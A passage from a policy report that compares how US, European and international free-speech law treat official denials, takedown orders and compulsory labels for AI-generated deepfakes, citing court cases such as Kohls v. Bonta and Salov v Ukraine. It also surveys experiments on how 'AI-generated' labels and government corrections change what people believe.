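People who intend to deceive will not add an icon to their work. This is a serious objection to Article 50(4), but a weaker one to the marking duty in Article 50(2), because an AI company's software marks the file whatever the user intends. A careful forger can still avoid the marks, partly because Article 50 applies to complete open-source AI systems but not to a bare model that somebody else must build into a system. The marking duty will therefore work better against careless fakes than against planned campaigns.

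Even a marked file may not help the person looking at it. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. The AI Act requires that people receive clear information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For hidden marks, the Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when somebody checks a file with a detection tool. This interpretation makes the law workable, but most people never check, so much depends on whether platforms and messaging apps read the marks and display the result.

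As honest publishers label more of their AI content, viewers may start to treat a missing label as proof that a video is real. Suppose 20 of 100 realistic videos of ministers are AI-generated. If publishers label 10 of the 20, then 10 of the 90 unlabelled videos are AI-generated, or 11%. If they label 18, then 2 of the 82 unlabelled videos are AI-generated, or about 2%. A viewer who trusts unlabelled videos would then usually be right, but the two unlabelled AI videos would probably come from the makers who most wanted to deceive.

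The labelling duty also leaves officials with the difficult task of deciding whether AI made a disputed recording. A politician filmed taking a bribe could complain to a regulator that a newspaper had published an unlabelled deepfake. If the newspaper insisted that the recording was genuine, the regulator would have to settle the question with the same imperfect tools as everyone else. The newspaper could appeal to a court, and the recording could stay online in the meantime. But if the regulator wrongly sided with the politician, its decision would look to the public much like an official certificate that the recording was fake.

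## What free-speech law in the United States and Europe allows

If a European regulator wrongly accused a newspaper of publishing a deepfake, the newspaper could argue in court that the decision violated its freedom of expression. An American regulator would probably never get the power to make such a decision. Judges have blocked laws against election deepfakes in California, Hawaii and Montana, and under the Californian law, courts rather than a regulator would have ruled on each video. American judges let governments restrict speech much less than European judges do, but both draw on the same arguments about who should decide what is true.

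### Mill, the market and the Sedition Act

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they cannot be wrong. He added that the opinion may be true or partly true, and that even if it is wholly false, people who never hear it defended forget why they believe the opposite. Mill also distinguished between presuming a view is true because nobody has managed to refute it and assuming it is true in order to forbid the attempt. An official denial leaves everyone free to attempt a refutation, while a binding finding can take away the material they would need.

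Mill was writing about opinions, though, and a forged video of a finance minister announcing a tax is not an opinion. It contains no part of the truth, and believing it improves nobody's understanding of taxation. His point about fallibility still applies, because officials make mistakes about forgeries too. India's Press Information Bureau, for example, stamped a genuine recruitment notice "fake".

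In 1919 the US Supreme Court upheld long prison sentences for people who had distributed anti-war leaflets. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that the best test of truth was an idea's power to win acceptance "in the competition of the market". Lawyers now call this argument the marketplace of ideas. In 1927 his colleague Louis Brandeis added that the remedy for falsehood is more speech, provided there is time to expose the falsehood through discussion.

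A separate argument is that officials may use laws against falsehood to punish their opponents. The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish false and malicious writing against the US government, Congress or the president. Truth was a defence, so on paper the act punished only lies. In practice, the government used it against newspaper editors who supported the opposition leader, Thomas Jefferson. Jefferson was vice-president at the time, an office the act did not protect. The Supreme Court never ruled on the act while it was in force, but in *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964) it described a broad consensus that the act had violated the First Amendment.

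The main objection to relying on a market in ideas is that it works only if truth has some advantage. Forging a video now takes far less time and money than checking one. Viewers who can't tell real clips from fake ones can't reward honest suppliers, and markets in second-hand goods fail in the same way. Brandeis's condition that there be time to expose a falsehood through discussion is also hard to meet when somebody releases a forgery the night before a vote.

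This is a good reply to anyone who thinks governments should do nothing. It justifies paying for independent checking, making AI companies mark their output and holding forgers liable for the damage they cause. It doesn't show that officials would judge disputed content well, and it doesn't address the motive the Sedition Act exposed.

### Why a lie can be protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The leading case on whether it protects lies is *United States v Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, the country's highest military award. A federal act made that lie a crime. The Supreme Court struck the act down by six votes to three, but the six justices in the majority did not agree on a legal test.

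In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), four Supreme Court justices, led by Anthony Kennedy, concluded that falsity alone doesn't remove a statement from the First Amendment's protection. Governments can punish fraud, defamation and perjury because those involve a recognised harm as well as a falsehood. For other lies, Kennedy required the government to show that the restriction was actually necessary to prevent a harm that the lie directly caused. He wrote that American constitutional tradition opposes the idea that the country needs "Oceania's Ministry of Truth", the censorship office in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

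Stephen Breyer, joined by Elena Kagan, applied a more flexible test. He asked whether the act harmed speech out of proportion to its benefits, and whether the government could achieve those benefits in a less damaging way. He thought this test suited lies about easily verifiable facts, but that laws against false statements about history, religion or politics needed stricter review. A political lie is more likely to change how people behave, he wrote, but prosecuting it is also more dangerous because a prosecution can change the result of an election.

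No justice in the case supported a general state power to rule on public controversies. Even the three dissenters, who would have upheld the medal law, thought it perilous to let the state decide what is true in history, the social sciences and other matters of public concern.

Kennedy and Breyer also agreed that the government could counter false claims by publishing a database of medal recipients that anyone could check. This is the best form of official denial, since it gives people the record and lets them draw the conclusion. In 2013 Congress replaced the act with one that covers only people who lie about medals to get money or another tangible benefit.

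In August 2026, a federal appeals court applied *Alvarez* to elections. Minnesota bans knowingly false statements made within 60 days of an election and intended to stop somebody from voting. A campaign group maintains that the state constitution bars convicted criminals from voting until they finish their sentence, including supervision after prison, although a state statute lets them vote once they leave prison. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Stras (2026) rejected the state's argument that their right to vote was a plain matter of fact. He held that each side was relying on a legal text, and that the government could not endorse one reading and make the other a crime without implicating the First Amendment. He also held that the ban did not resemble a fraud law, because a speaker could be guilty even if nobody acted on the false statement.

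The court ordered a preliminary injunction, a temporary block while the case continues, to protect the group and its members, according to LAW.co's *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Keith Ellison* (2026). The dispute was about what the law means. A finding that a post is "misleading" fully raises that difficulty of interpretation, but a finding that AI made a video raises less of it because it doesn't depend on interpreting a constitution.

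### Election deepfakes in court

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts satirical videos under the name Mr Reagan, published a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom of California denounced it, and that September he signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page kept by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

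The first law, AB 2839, covered realistic altered audio and video that showed candidates doing or saying things they had not, if it was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such content could sue its distributor. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez (2025) struck the law down in August 2025, after provisionally blocking it in October 2024.

Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free-speech law, which judges use when a law restricts speech because of its content. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and chose the least restrictive means. California met the first requirement because Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections. He mentioned the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary.

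The law failed the second part because it punished fakes that damaged a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, and because it allowed candidates to post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer. It also let any recipient sue, which allowed "almost anyone to act as a censorship czar". Mendez thought California could instead have covered only lies that actually interfere with voting, or demonstrable falsehoods about when and where to vote, or let only the injured candidate sue. The state could also pay for public education or set up committees to combat deceptive election content.

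A legislature could easily correct the bias towards flattering fakes, but the other problems are harder to fix because any law aimed at false depictions of candidates regulates speech by its content and will therefore face strict scrutiny. Stras's ruling also makes Mendez's suggestion about voting information less certain, although there is much less room to dispute the date of an election than who is entitled to vote.

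Mendez's reasoning is weakest on alternatives. California's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. Mendez preferred the challengers' expert, who pointed to X's user-written Community Notes and its chatbot, Grok, as scalable solutions already in use. Widespread use is weak evidence that a tool works. But under strict scrutiny the state has to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that California had not explored them.

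The New Hampshire robocalls suggest that existing laws can deal with some deceptive synthetic media. The federal communications regulator fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, mainly because he had faked the caller's number, so no official had to rule on whether the message was true. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

The second Californian law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported. Judge Mendez struck it down on 5 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal safe harbour statute. American platforms, unlike Indian ones, can't lose this protection by ignoring an official's notice, so an American state can't use the threat of losing it to get content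 removed. California appealed in September 2025. The briefs filed by March 2026 concern AB 2655, and the appeal was apparently still undecided in early December.

In January 2026, a court also struck down Hawaii's law, which banned deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote. Judge Shanlyn Park found that the law discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026).

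Montana's case is the most instructive because an official there had to decide what a doctored picture meant. A group run by Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, sent mailers with doctored images of politicians holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. State law makes it illegal, within 60 days of voting, to distribute an election communication that the sender knew or should have known was a deepfake, but it exempts satire. Jennifer Carlson, a Republican legislator pictured with an AI-generated flag, complained that the mailer was meant to injure her reputation or deceive voters. On 20 August 2026 Christopher Gallus, the state's commissioner of political practices, dismissed the complaints. *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Gallus found the mailers "humorous or outlandish" enough to count as satire.

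The dismissal came the day before a judge was due to hear Bartel's challenge. *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* describes it as a reversal of the commissioner's earlier view. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which published that account, represents Bartel and has an interest in describing it that way, but the complaints had been public since April, and the primary election was over by the time Gallus ruled. Carlson could reasonably say that the picture was false, and Bartel that it was a joke, so someone planning another mailer could not know which of them the commissioner would believe.

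On 16 September Judge Susan Watters barred Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against Bartel and his group. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that Watters found they had good reason to fear enforcement. The order protects only them, so the law still applies to everyone else in Montana.

Minnesota's separate ban on election deepfakes, passed in 2023, remains in force. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to harm a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it. In February 2026 an appeals court refused a preliminary injunction because Franson had waited 16 months to ask for one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X has also sued, but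 in December 2025 a judge denied its request for an early judgment because X had not shown that the law could harm it, as Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025) reports.

The Minnesota ban has survived on grounds of delay and standing, the requirement that a plaintiff has suffered or faces a real injury. Neither ruling settles whether the ban is constitutional. The state's expert on deepfakes, a Stanford professor, used a chatbot to draft a declaration that cited articles that did not exist, and the judge excluded his testimony.

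A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought a law against AI-generated intimate images was much easier to defend than California's law, which restricted protected political speech. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images, when shared without consent, within 48 hours of a valid complaint. The harm comes from the lack of consent, so nobody has to decide whether viewers believed the picture.

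There is no equivalent for elections. In September 2026, Shapanka noted in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among state laws.

### Compulsory labels

American courts treat an order to say something as seriously as an order to keep quiet. In *Riley v National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of the money reached the charity. The required figure was true, but the court held that speakers, not the government, decide what to say.

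The main exception covers commerce. Since *Zauderer v Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), governments have been able to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, such as ingredients, as long as the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. Courts have also upheld rules requiring political advertisements to identify who paid for them, under a test milder than strict scrutiny.

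California cited the campaign finance cases to defend AB 2839's rule that satire could stay up if it carried a notice saying it was manipulated. Mendez refused to apply the milder test. The notice had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He cited an appeals court ruling against a San Francisco health warning that would have covered 20% of each advertisement for sugary drinks. India's abandoned proposal for a label covering 10% of the picture might have faced the same objection.

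A smaller label would still be compelled speech. Montana's law requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements that contain AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Because it burdens only attacks on candidates, it is open to Mendez's objection about flattering fakes. A rule that covered every realistic AI-generated political advertisement and required only a short notice in the corner would have a better chance in court. But a state could still easily lose, because the appeals court for the western states held in 2024 that even a pure transparency measure gets strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech.

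Duties on AI companies are easier to defend. A federal judge refused to block a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data, and the state was defending that ruling on appeal in 2026, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A rule that image generators must add an invisible watermark seems similar, because it regulates a product and doesn't visibly change the user's picture. A company could argue that the output is the user's speech and the state is altering it, but that argument is much weaker for an invisible mark than for a caption.

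"Made with AI" is a factual statement that a company can check against its own records. A compulsory notice reading "false" makes the speaker state the government's side of an argument, so US courts would almost certainly strike it down. Singapore's correction notices would fail in the United States for the same reason.

### Where government speech becomes coercion

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict other people's speech but leaves it free to speak for itself. A government department may call a video fake, publish its reasons and urge people not to share it, and it doesn't have to give the other side equal space.

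A person wrongly accused by the government has little recourse. In the 1970s police in Louisville, Kentucky, sent shopkeepers a leaflet of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer. He had been arrested once, and the court later dismissed the charge. The Supreme Court held in *Paul v Davis* (1976) that the damage to his reputation did not by itself violate his constitutional rights. By that reasoning, a reporter could not bring a constitutional claim solely because the White House called her genuine footage AI-generated.

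Officials may not, however, use their position to make others suppress speech. A Rhode Island commission used to send book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for young people. It could not ban publications or fine anyone, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. In *Bantam Books v Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. The scheme worked much as India's fact-check unit would have, by putting pressure on an intermediary that had little reason to defend any one book.

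The court restated the rule unanimously in *National Rifle Association v Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their links with the NRA, the gun lobby. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it cut those links. The justices held that officials may criticise a group harshly but may not threaten others with legal trouble to punish or suppress its speech. Judges look at the whole context, including the words used, the official's power over the recipient and whether the recipient took the message as a threat.

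A month later *Murthy v Missouri* showed how hard such a claim is for an ordinary user. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to delete posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The court dismissed the case 6–3 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible for particular removals, or were likely to cause more. It did not decide whether the pressure was coercion.

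American law forbids the government from pressuring platforms to remove what it calls fake, but only an unusually well-informed victim can enforce the rule. The NRA knew whom Vullo had contacted and what she had allegedly offered, information that a user whose post disappears usually lacks. Publishing every request that officials send to platforms would help users more than a stricter legal test.

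Even a body without legal powers can fail politically. On 27 April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate its existing work on topics such as Russian propaganda and smugglers' lies to migrants. The department said that the board had no authority to act and would not monitor Americans, but only after critics had begun calling it a "Ministry of Truth". They also attacked its director, the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz, over her past political comments. The department paused the board on 18 May and abolished it in August.

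Nothing about the board was clearly unlawful, and some of the attacks misdescribed it. But the department had given the new board a grand name without publishing a charter, so the public had to trust the department about the board's limits. The Press Information Bureau's rules specify what it checks and against which records, and any American equivalent would need rules at least that specific from the day it opened.

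### Europe's proportionality test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression in 46 countries. Unlike the First Amendment, it lists reasons for restricting speech, among them national security, public safety, the prevention of disorder or crime, health, and the reputation or rights of others. A restriction must have a clear basis in law, serve one of these aims and be "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights interprets "necessary" to mean that the restriction meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim.

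The European Convention on Human Rights does not list preventing falsehood among the legitimate aims for restricting speech, and neither does India's constitution. But the Convention does list protecting "the rights of others", which is broad enough to include voters' right to a fair election, so a European government can usually name a legitimate aim. It has more difficulty showing that a restriction is necessary. The European Court of Human Rights also separates statements of fact, which a court may ask a speaker to substantiate, from value judgements, which nobody can prove.

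*Salov v Ukraine* (2005) involved the paper equivalent of a deepfake. During Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, somebody forged an issue of the parliament's newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma had died. Sergey Salov, a lawyer working for a rival candidate, passed on a few copies. A Ukrainian court convicted him of interfering with the right to vote and gave him a suspended five-year prison sentence, and he lost his licence to practise.

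The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10, which it held does not forbid people to discuss or pass on information even if they strongly suspect that it is untrue. Salov had not made the forgery, he had doubts about it, he had given copies to only a few people, and the penalty was severe. The ruling protects a person who shares a suspicious video and asks whether it is real. It does much less to protect the forger, whose case the judges did not have to decide.

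In *Brzeziński v Poland* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Polish procedure that allowed a judge to rule within 24 hours on false claims in campaign material. Zenon Brzeziński, a candidate in a 2006 local election, had distributed a booklet criticising the mayor and councillors. The Polish courts ordered him to stop distributing it, correct and apologise for his claims, and pay money to charity.

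The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a fast remedy against false claims during a campaign can serve a legitimate purpose. It objected to how the Polish courts had used the remedy, because they treated the applicant's criticisms as lies almost at once and gave too little weight to their place in a debate about local government. A short deadline therefore doesn't make a court procedure unlawful in itself, and France's election procedure could survive on that basis. But a judge who rules quickly must still ask whether a claim has some factual basis or is simply a harsh opinion.

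Europe's courts have also accepted a much broader restriction. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU's governments banned the Russian state channels RT and Sputnik from broadcasting, on the ground that they spread propaganda in support of the war. The EU's General Court upheld the ban that July, after RT's French company challenged it. The judges stressed that the measure was temporary and that the Russian state controlled RT. An American court would be very unlikely to uphold such a ban, which shows that Europe's proportionality test can permit severe restrictions on speech in a crisis.

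Article 10 also covers labels. In *Macatė v Lithuania* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered a book of fairy tales that included same-sex couples and had gone back on sale with a warning that it might harm children under 14. Readers could still buy the book, but the court found a violation because the label's purpose was to present same-sex relationships as inferior. A neutral notice that AI generated a picture has a far better purpose, but the case shows that a European state can't defend a label just because the work is still available.

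### The international covenant and the rapporteurs

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a global treaty, sets a similar test. A restriction must be provided by law and necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Here too, falsity alone is not a ground for restriction. The United States and India are parties to the covenant, but Singapore is not.

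In March 2017 the free-expression rapporteurs of the United Nations, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights issued a joint declaration on "fake news" with their counterpart at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It said that general bans on spreading information, based on vague ideas such as "false news" or "non-objective information", are incompatible with international standards and "should be abolished". India's 2023 rule, which uses the phrase "fake or false or misleading", closely fits that description.

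The rapporteurs also said that state actors should not make or spread statements that they know, or reasonably should know, to be false, and should take care to publish reliable information. The White House breached that standard by publishing an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong. The declaration is not legally binding, so no court can enforce it.

### The three measures compared

Suppose a video released a week before an election appears to show a governor taking a bribe, and her office says AI made it. Her government could deny that the video is real, order its removal or require a label.

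| Measure | First Amendment | Article 10 of the European Convention | Article 19 of the covenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official denial | Lawful unless it carries a threat | Lawful, though a person wrongly accused may have a claim | Lawful, but officials should not knowingly mislead |
| Binding finding by a ministry | Almost certainly unlawful | Probably unlawful without a prompt, fair hearing | Unlawful if falsity is the only ground |
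| Binding finding by a court | Possible for defamation or fraud | Possible if the hearing is fair and the sanction mild | Possible on a listed ground |
| Duty to label AI content | Doubtful for political speech, stronger for AI companies | Probably lawful if narrow and neutral | Probably lawful if narrow and neutral |

All three bodies of law allow the governor's office to call the video fake, even if the office is lying. In Europe the person who filmed it has somewhat more protection than Edward Davis had, because the convention's right to private life covers serious attacks on reputation. The filmer would still have to sue, and the election would be over before the court ruled.

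An American ministry could not order the video's removal on its own finding. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to hold back material briefly before a judge rules, but only under strict conditions. *Freedman v Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, required the censor to go to court promptly and prove the case there. That procedure would suit the short emergency order that defenders of official certification want. But film censors were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. An official who proved only that the video was false would still lose.

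A governor shown in a forged video before a vote could sue for defamation. US law would require her, as a public official, to prove that the publisher knew the video was false or recklessly ignored the risk. This rule protects the thousands of people who shared the video because they believed it, but it does little to protect the forger, who knew it was false, if she can find him. Judges also rarely order a publisher to take something down before a full trial, so she would probably get damages long after the vote.

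A European judge could issue an order before polling day if the filmer had a chance to answer the governor's evidence and the order went no further than necessary. A ministry would find it much harder to justify the same order, because it answers to the governor's party or to her rivals. These are predictions based on *Salov* and *Brzeziński*, since the Strasbourg court has apparently not yet decided a deepfake case.

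The labelling duties in the EU's AI Act fit Article 10 reasonably well. They apply equally to flattering and damaging deepfakes, and they let satirists put the notice where it won't spoil the work. In the United States, a duty on AI companies to mark files would probably survive a constitutional challenge, but a required visible label on political speech might not. If the filmer insisted that the governor's video was genuine, an American state alleging a missing label would have to prove in court that AI had made the video, whereas a European regulator could make that finding itself, subject to appeal.

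## How people respond to labels and official denials

American and European officials may lawfully call the governor's video fake, but a denial helps only if viewers believe it, and believing an incorrect one does harm. Researchers usually study these reactions in online surveys, where they show people the same posts, add a label for a randomly chosen group and compare how true each group finds the posts. Most of the effects are small, and researchers often express them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. A fall of 0.2 SD would move a typical person's rating from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

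### What an "AI-generated" label does to belief

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which nearly 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Some versions came from journalists or fact-checked stories, and others from ChatGPT. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of the headlines by 2.7 percentage points, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.3. The AI label reduced belief in true and false headlines about equally, and it also reduced belief in human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled.

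A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, suggested why. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished a journalist's text, or written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label had no detectable effect. Without an explanation, people reacted as if AI had written the whole article. An unexplained label on a minister's faithfully dubbed speech could mislead viewers in the same way.

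In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), a "false" label by 0.23 and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD. Labels that mentioned only AI barely changed people's stated willingness to share or like the post.

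Every post in that study was misleading, so it could not show what labels do to true claims. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 posts that combined true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But labels made them less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI images.

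People who saw labels also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with genuine photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, although the difference was barely statistically significant. This matters for a state certifier because an AI label will never appear on old footage with a wrong caption, such as the Dubai airport video.

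Other studies find that AI labels reduce belief in accurate content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on political news posts lowered belief and willingness to share even when the claims were true. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a label on an article about a universal basic income. Their sample of 3,861 British adults was unusually good because the survey company had recruited people at random from postal addresses. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and made readers less interested in the policy, but did not change their support for it.

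The results for false content are less consistent. *It Works When It Works* reports that labels on political images made people think humans had played a smaller part in creating them, but did not change how true the images seemed. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang (2026) found that disclosing that AI had written a science post made correct posts less credible. It also made false posts more credible, according to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*. This was a fairly small study of text, so it is weak evidence about deepfakes. Still, a government can't assume that an AI label will make people doubt false content.

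A label can also change how people see a message without making it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 points whether the label credited AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the label. This doesn't necessarily mean the labels failed, since a good argument for paying athletes is just as good if AI wrote it.

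A fabricated confession is different, because it has no value as evidence once viewers know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, using deepfakes of somebody admitting to a crime or moral transgression. Most participants who first read a warning that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The samples were small, and asking about guilt straight after the video may have encouraged participants to treat it as evidence. The result still suggests that a warning may not undo the damage to a candidate shown in a deepfake.

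*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment with a deepfake in which a supposed witness accuses somebody of a crime. Giving viewers other reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning more effective. This suggests that attacking whoever appears in a video might not strengthen an official denial.

### What people infer from a missing label

Readers may take a missing label as a sign that somebody has checked a story and found it true. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. In their first experiment, warnings lowered belief in marked headlines by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised belief in unmarked ones by about 0.01. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that this inference from a missing label was "actually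 perfectly rational", because readers can't tell whether an unmarked story has passed a check or was never checked. Adding "verified" tags to true stories removed the effect.

Researchers have since looked for the same effect with AI labels, and their results conflict. Altay and Gilardi found no detectable change in belief in unlabelled headlines. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that labelling only some images made the others seem more authentic. In *It Works When It Works*, seeing labels made people think that unlabelled synthetic images were more authentic but also made them more suspicious of images in general, so the total effect was close to zero.

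In the German experiment in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), 877 Instagram users judged 12 posts in April 2025, six with AI images and six with real news photographs. In the groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images carried one. "AI-generated" labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the labelled images by 0.27 SD and "misleading" labels lowered it by 0.28 SD. The perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by about 0.06 SD.

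Most of that gain seems to have gone to the real photographs, which is a benefit. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in unlabelled AI images rose by only 0.011, which could be chance, while belief in labelled ones fell by about 0.09. If those figures held outside the experiment, labelling half of all AI images would clearly reduce belief in AI images overall. Labelling one in ten would achieve almost nothing, because gains of 0.011 on the nine unlabelled images would roughly cancel the loss of 0.09 on the labelled one. This estimate is pessimistic, because the gains would probably shrink if people seldom saw labels. But a government that labels only a few fakes should not expect to improve what the public believes overall by much.

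Readers may also take a government's silence about a story as a sign that it is true, as Eugene Tan warned in Singapore. India's Press Information Bureau makes this more likely by almost never using its "true" verdict.

### Does it matter who applies the label?

None of the experiments on AI labels described so far put a government's name on the label. Most of the labels looked like a platform's own, and the "false" label in Wittenberg and colleagues' study credited independent fact-checkers. There is better evidence on distrust of fact-checkers. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), by Cameron Martel and David Rand, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% on average, and by about 13% among those who trusted fact-checkers least.

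A government's label might also keep some of its effect among people who distrust the government. But a ministry denying a story about itself has an obvious stake in it, while even someone who thinks fact-checkers are biased may accept that they have no personal stake in a story about a celebrity. Republicans have generally trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats have, while trust in a government tends to change with the party in power. Many people could therefore stop trusting official labels after an election, even if the labels were as accurate as before.

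Two older American experiments suggest when people believe what a government says. In *Seeking Formula for Misinformation Treatment in Public Health Crises* (2020), Toni van der Meer and Yan Jin tested corrections of a false claim about a disease outbreak. Corrections from a government health agency or a news organisation made people's beliefs more accurate than corrections from another social media user did. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Adam Berinsky tested denials of the rumour that President Barack Obama's health law would create "death panels" to decide who got treatment. The most effective denial came from a Republican politician, whose party opposed the law.

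A health agency correcting a rumour about a virus is well placed to persuade people, since it has expertise and little reason to lie. A minister denying that he took a bribe is poorly placed to persuade them, because people would expect him to deny it whether or not he took it.

*How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, describes a 2023 survey about Singapore's online falsehoods law, with 1,004 responses. In each of ten real cases, more than 80% of respondents said they believed the government's clarification rather than the original post. Over half thought the law was effective in preventing the spread of falsehoods, but only slightly more than a third thought it stopped people from creating them.

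RSIS concludes that the law is "fit for purpose", but its survey doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The published summary mentions no comparison group that saw the posts without the corrections, so some respondents may have disbelieved the posts even without them. People may also hesitate to tell a researcher that they reject their government's account. Singaporeans tend to report high trust in their government, so a similar notice might be much less persuasive in a country where few people trust the ministry that issued it.

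The survey also measured whether people believed a clarification. Believing one is only good if it is right. If 80% of readers would believe a correction notice whatever its accuracy, a wrong notice about The Online Citizen would mislead most of them. MDDI complained that the site kept spreading falsehoods despite repeated directions. This is evidence that the notices did not deter the publisher, but it does not show whether they informed its readers.

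There appears to be no comparable study of how Indians react to the Press Information Bureau's "fake" stamp. In experiments in India, corrections of Covid-19 misinformation reduced belief and sharing by between 5% and 12%, but the experiments did not test the bureau's stamp. A useful experiment would attribute the same corrections, some accurate and some inaccurate, to the bureau, an independent site such as Alt News, and a platform, and record which party each participant supports.

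People who use social media worry about who holds the power to label. Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held online discussions with 18 people in the United States and the EU. Abuse of power was a central concern, and participants disagreed widely about whom they would trust to do the labelling. In the survey, 76% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. But 49% of the group that saw only correct labels thought some genuine images had been wrongly labelled. The question may have prompted that suspicion, but an official labeller should expect people to suspect errors even when it has made none.

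### Can politicians escape blame by crying fake?

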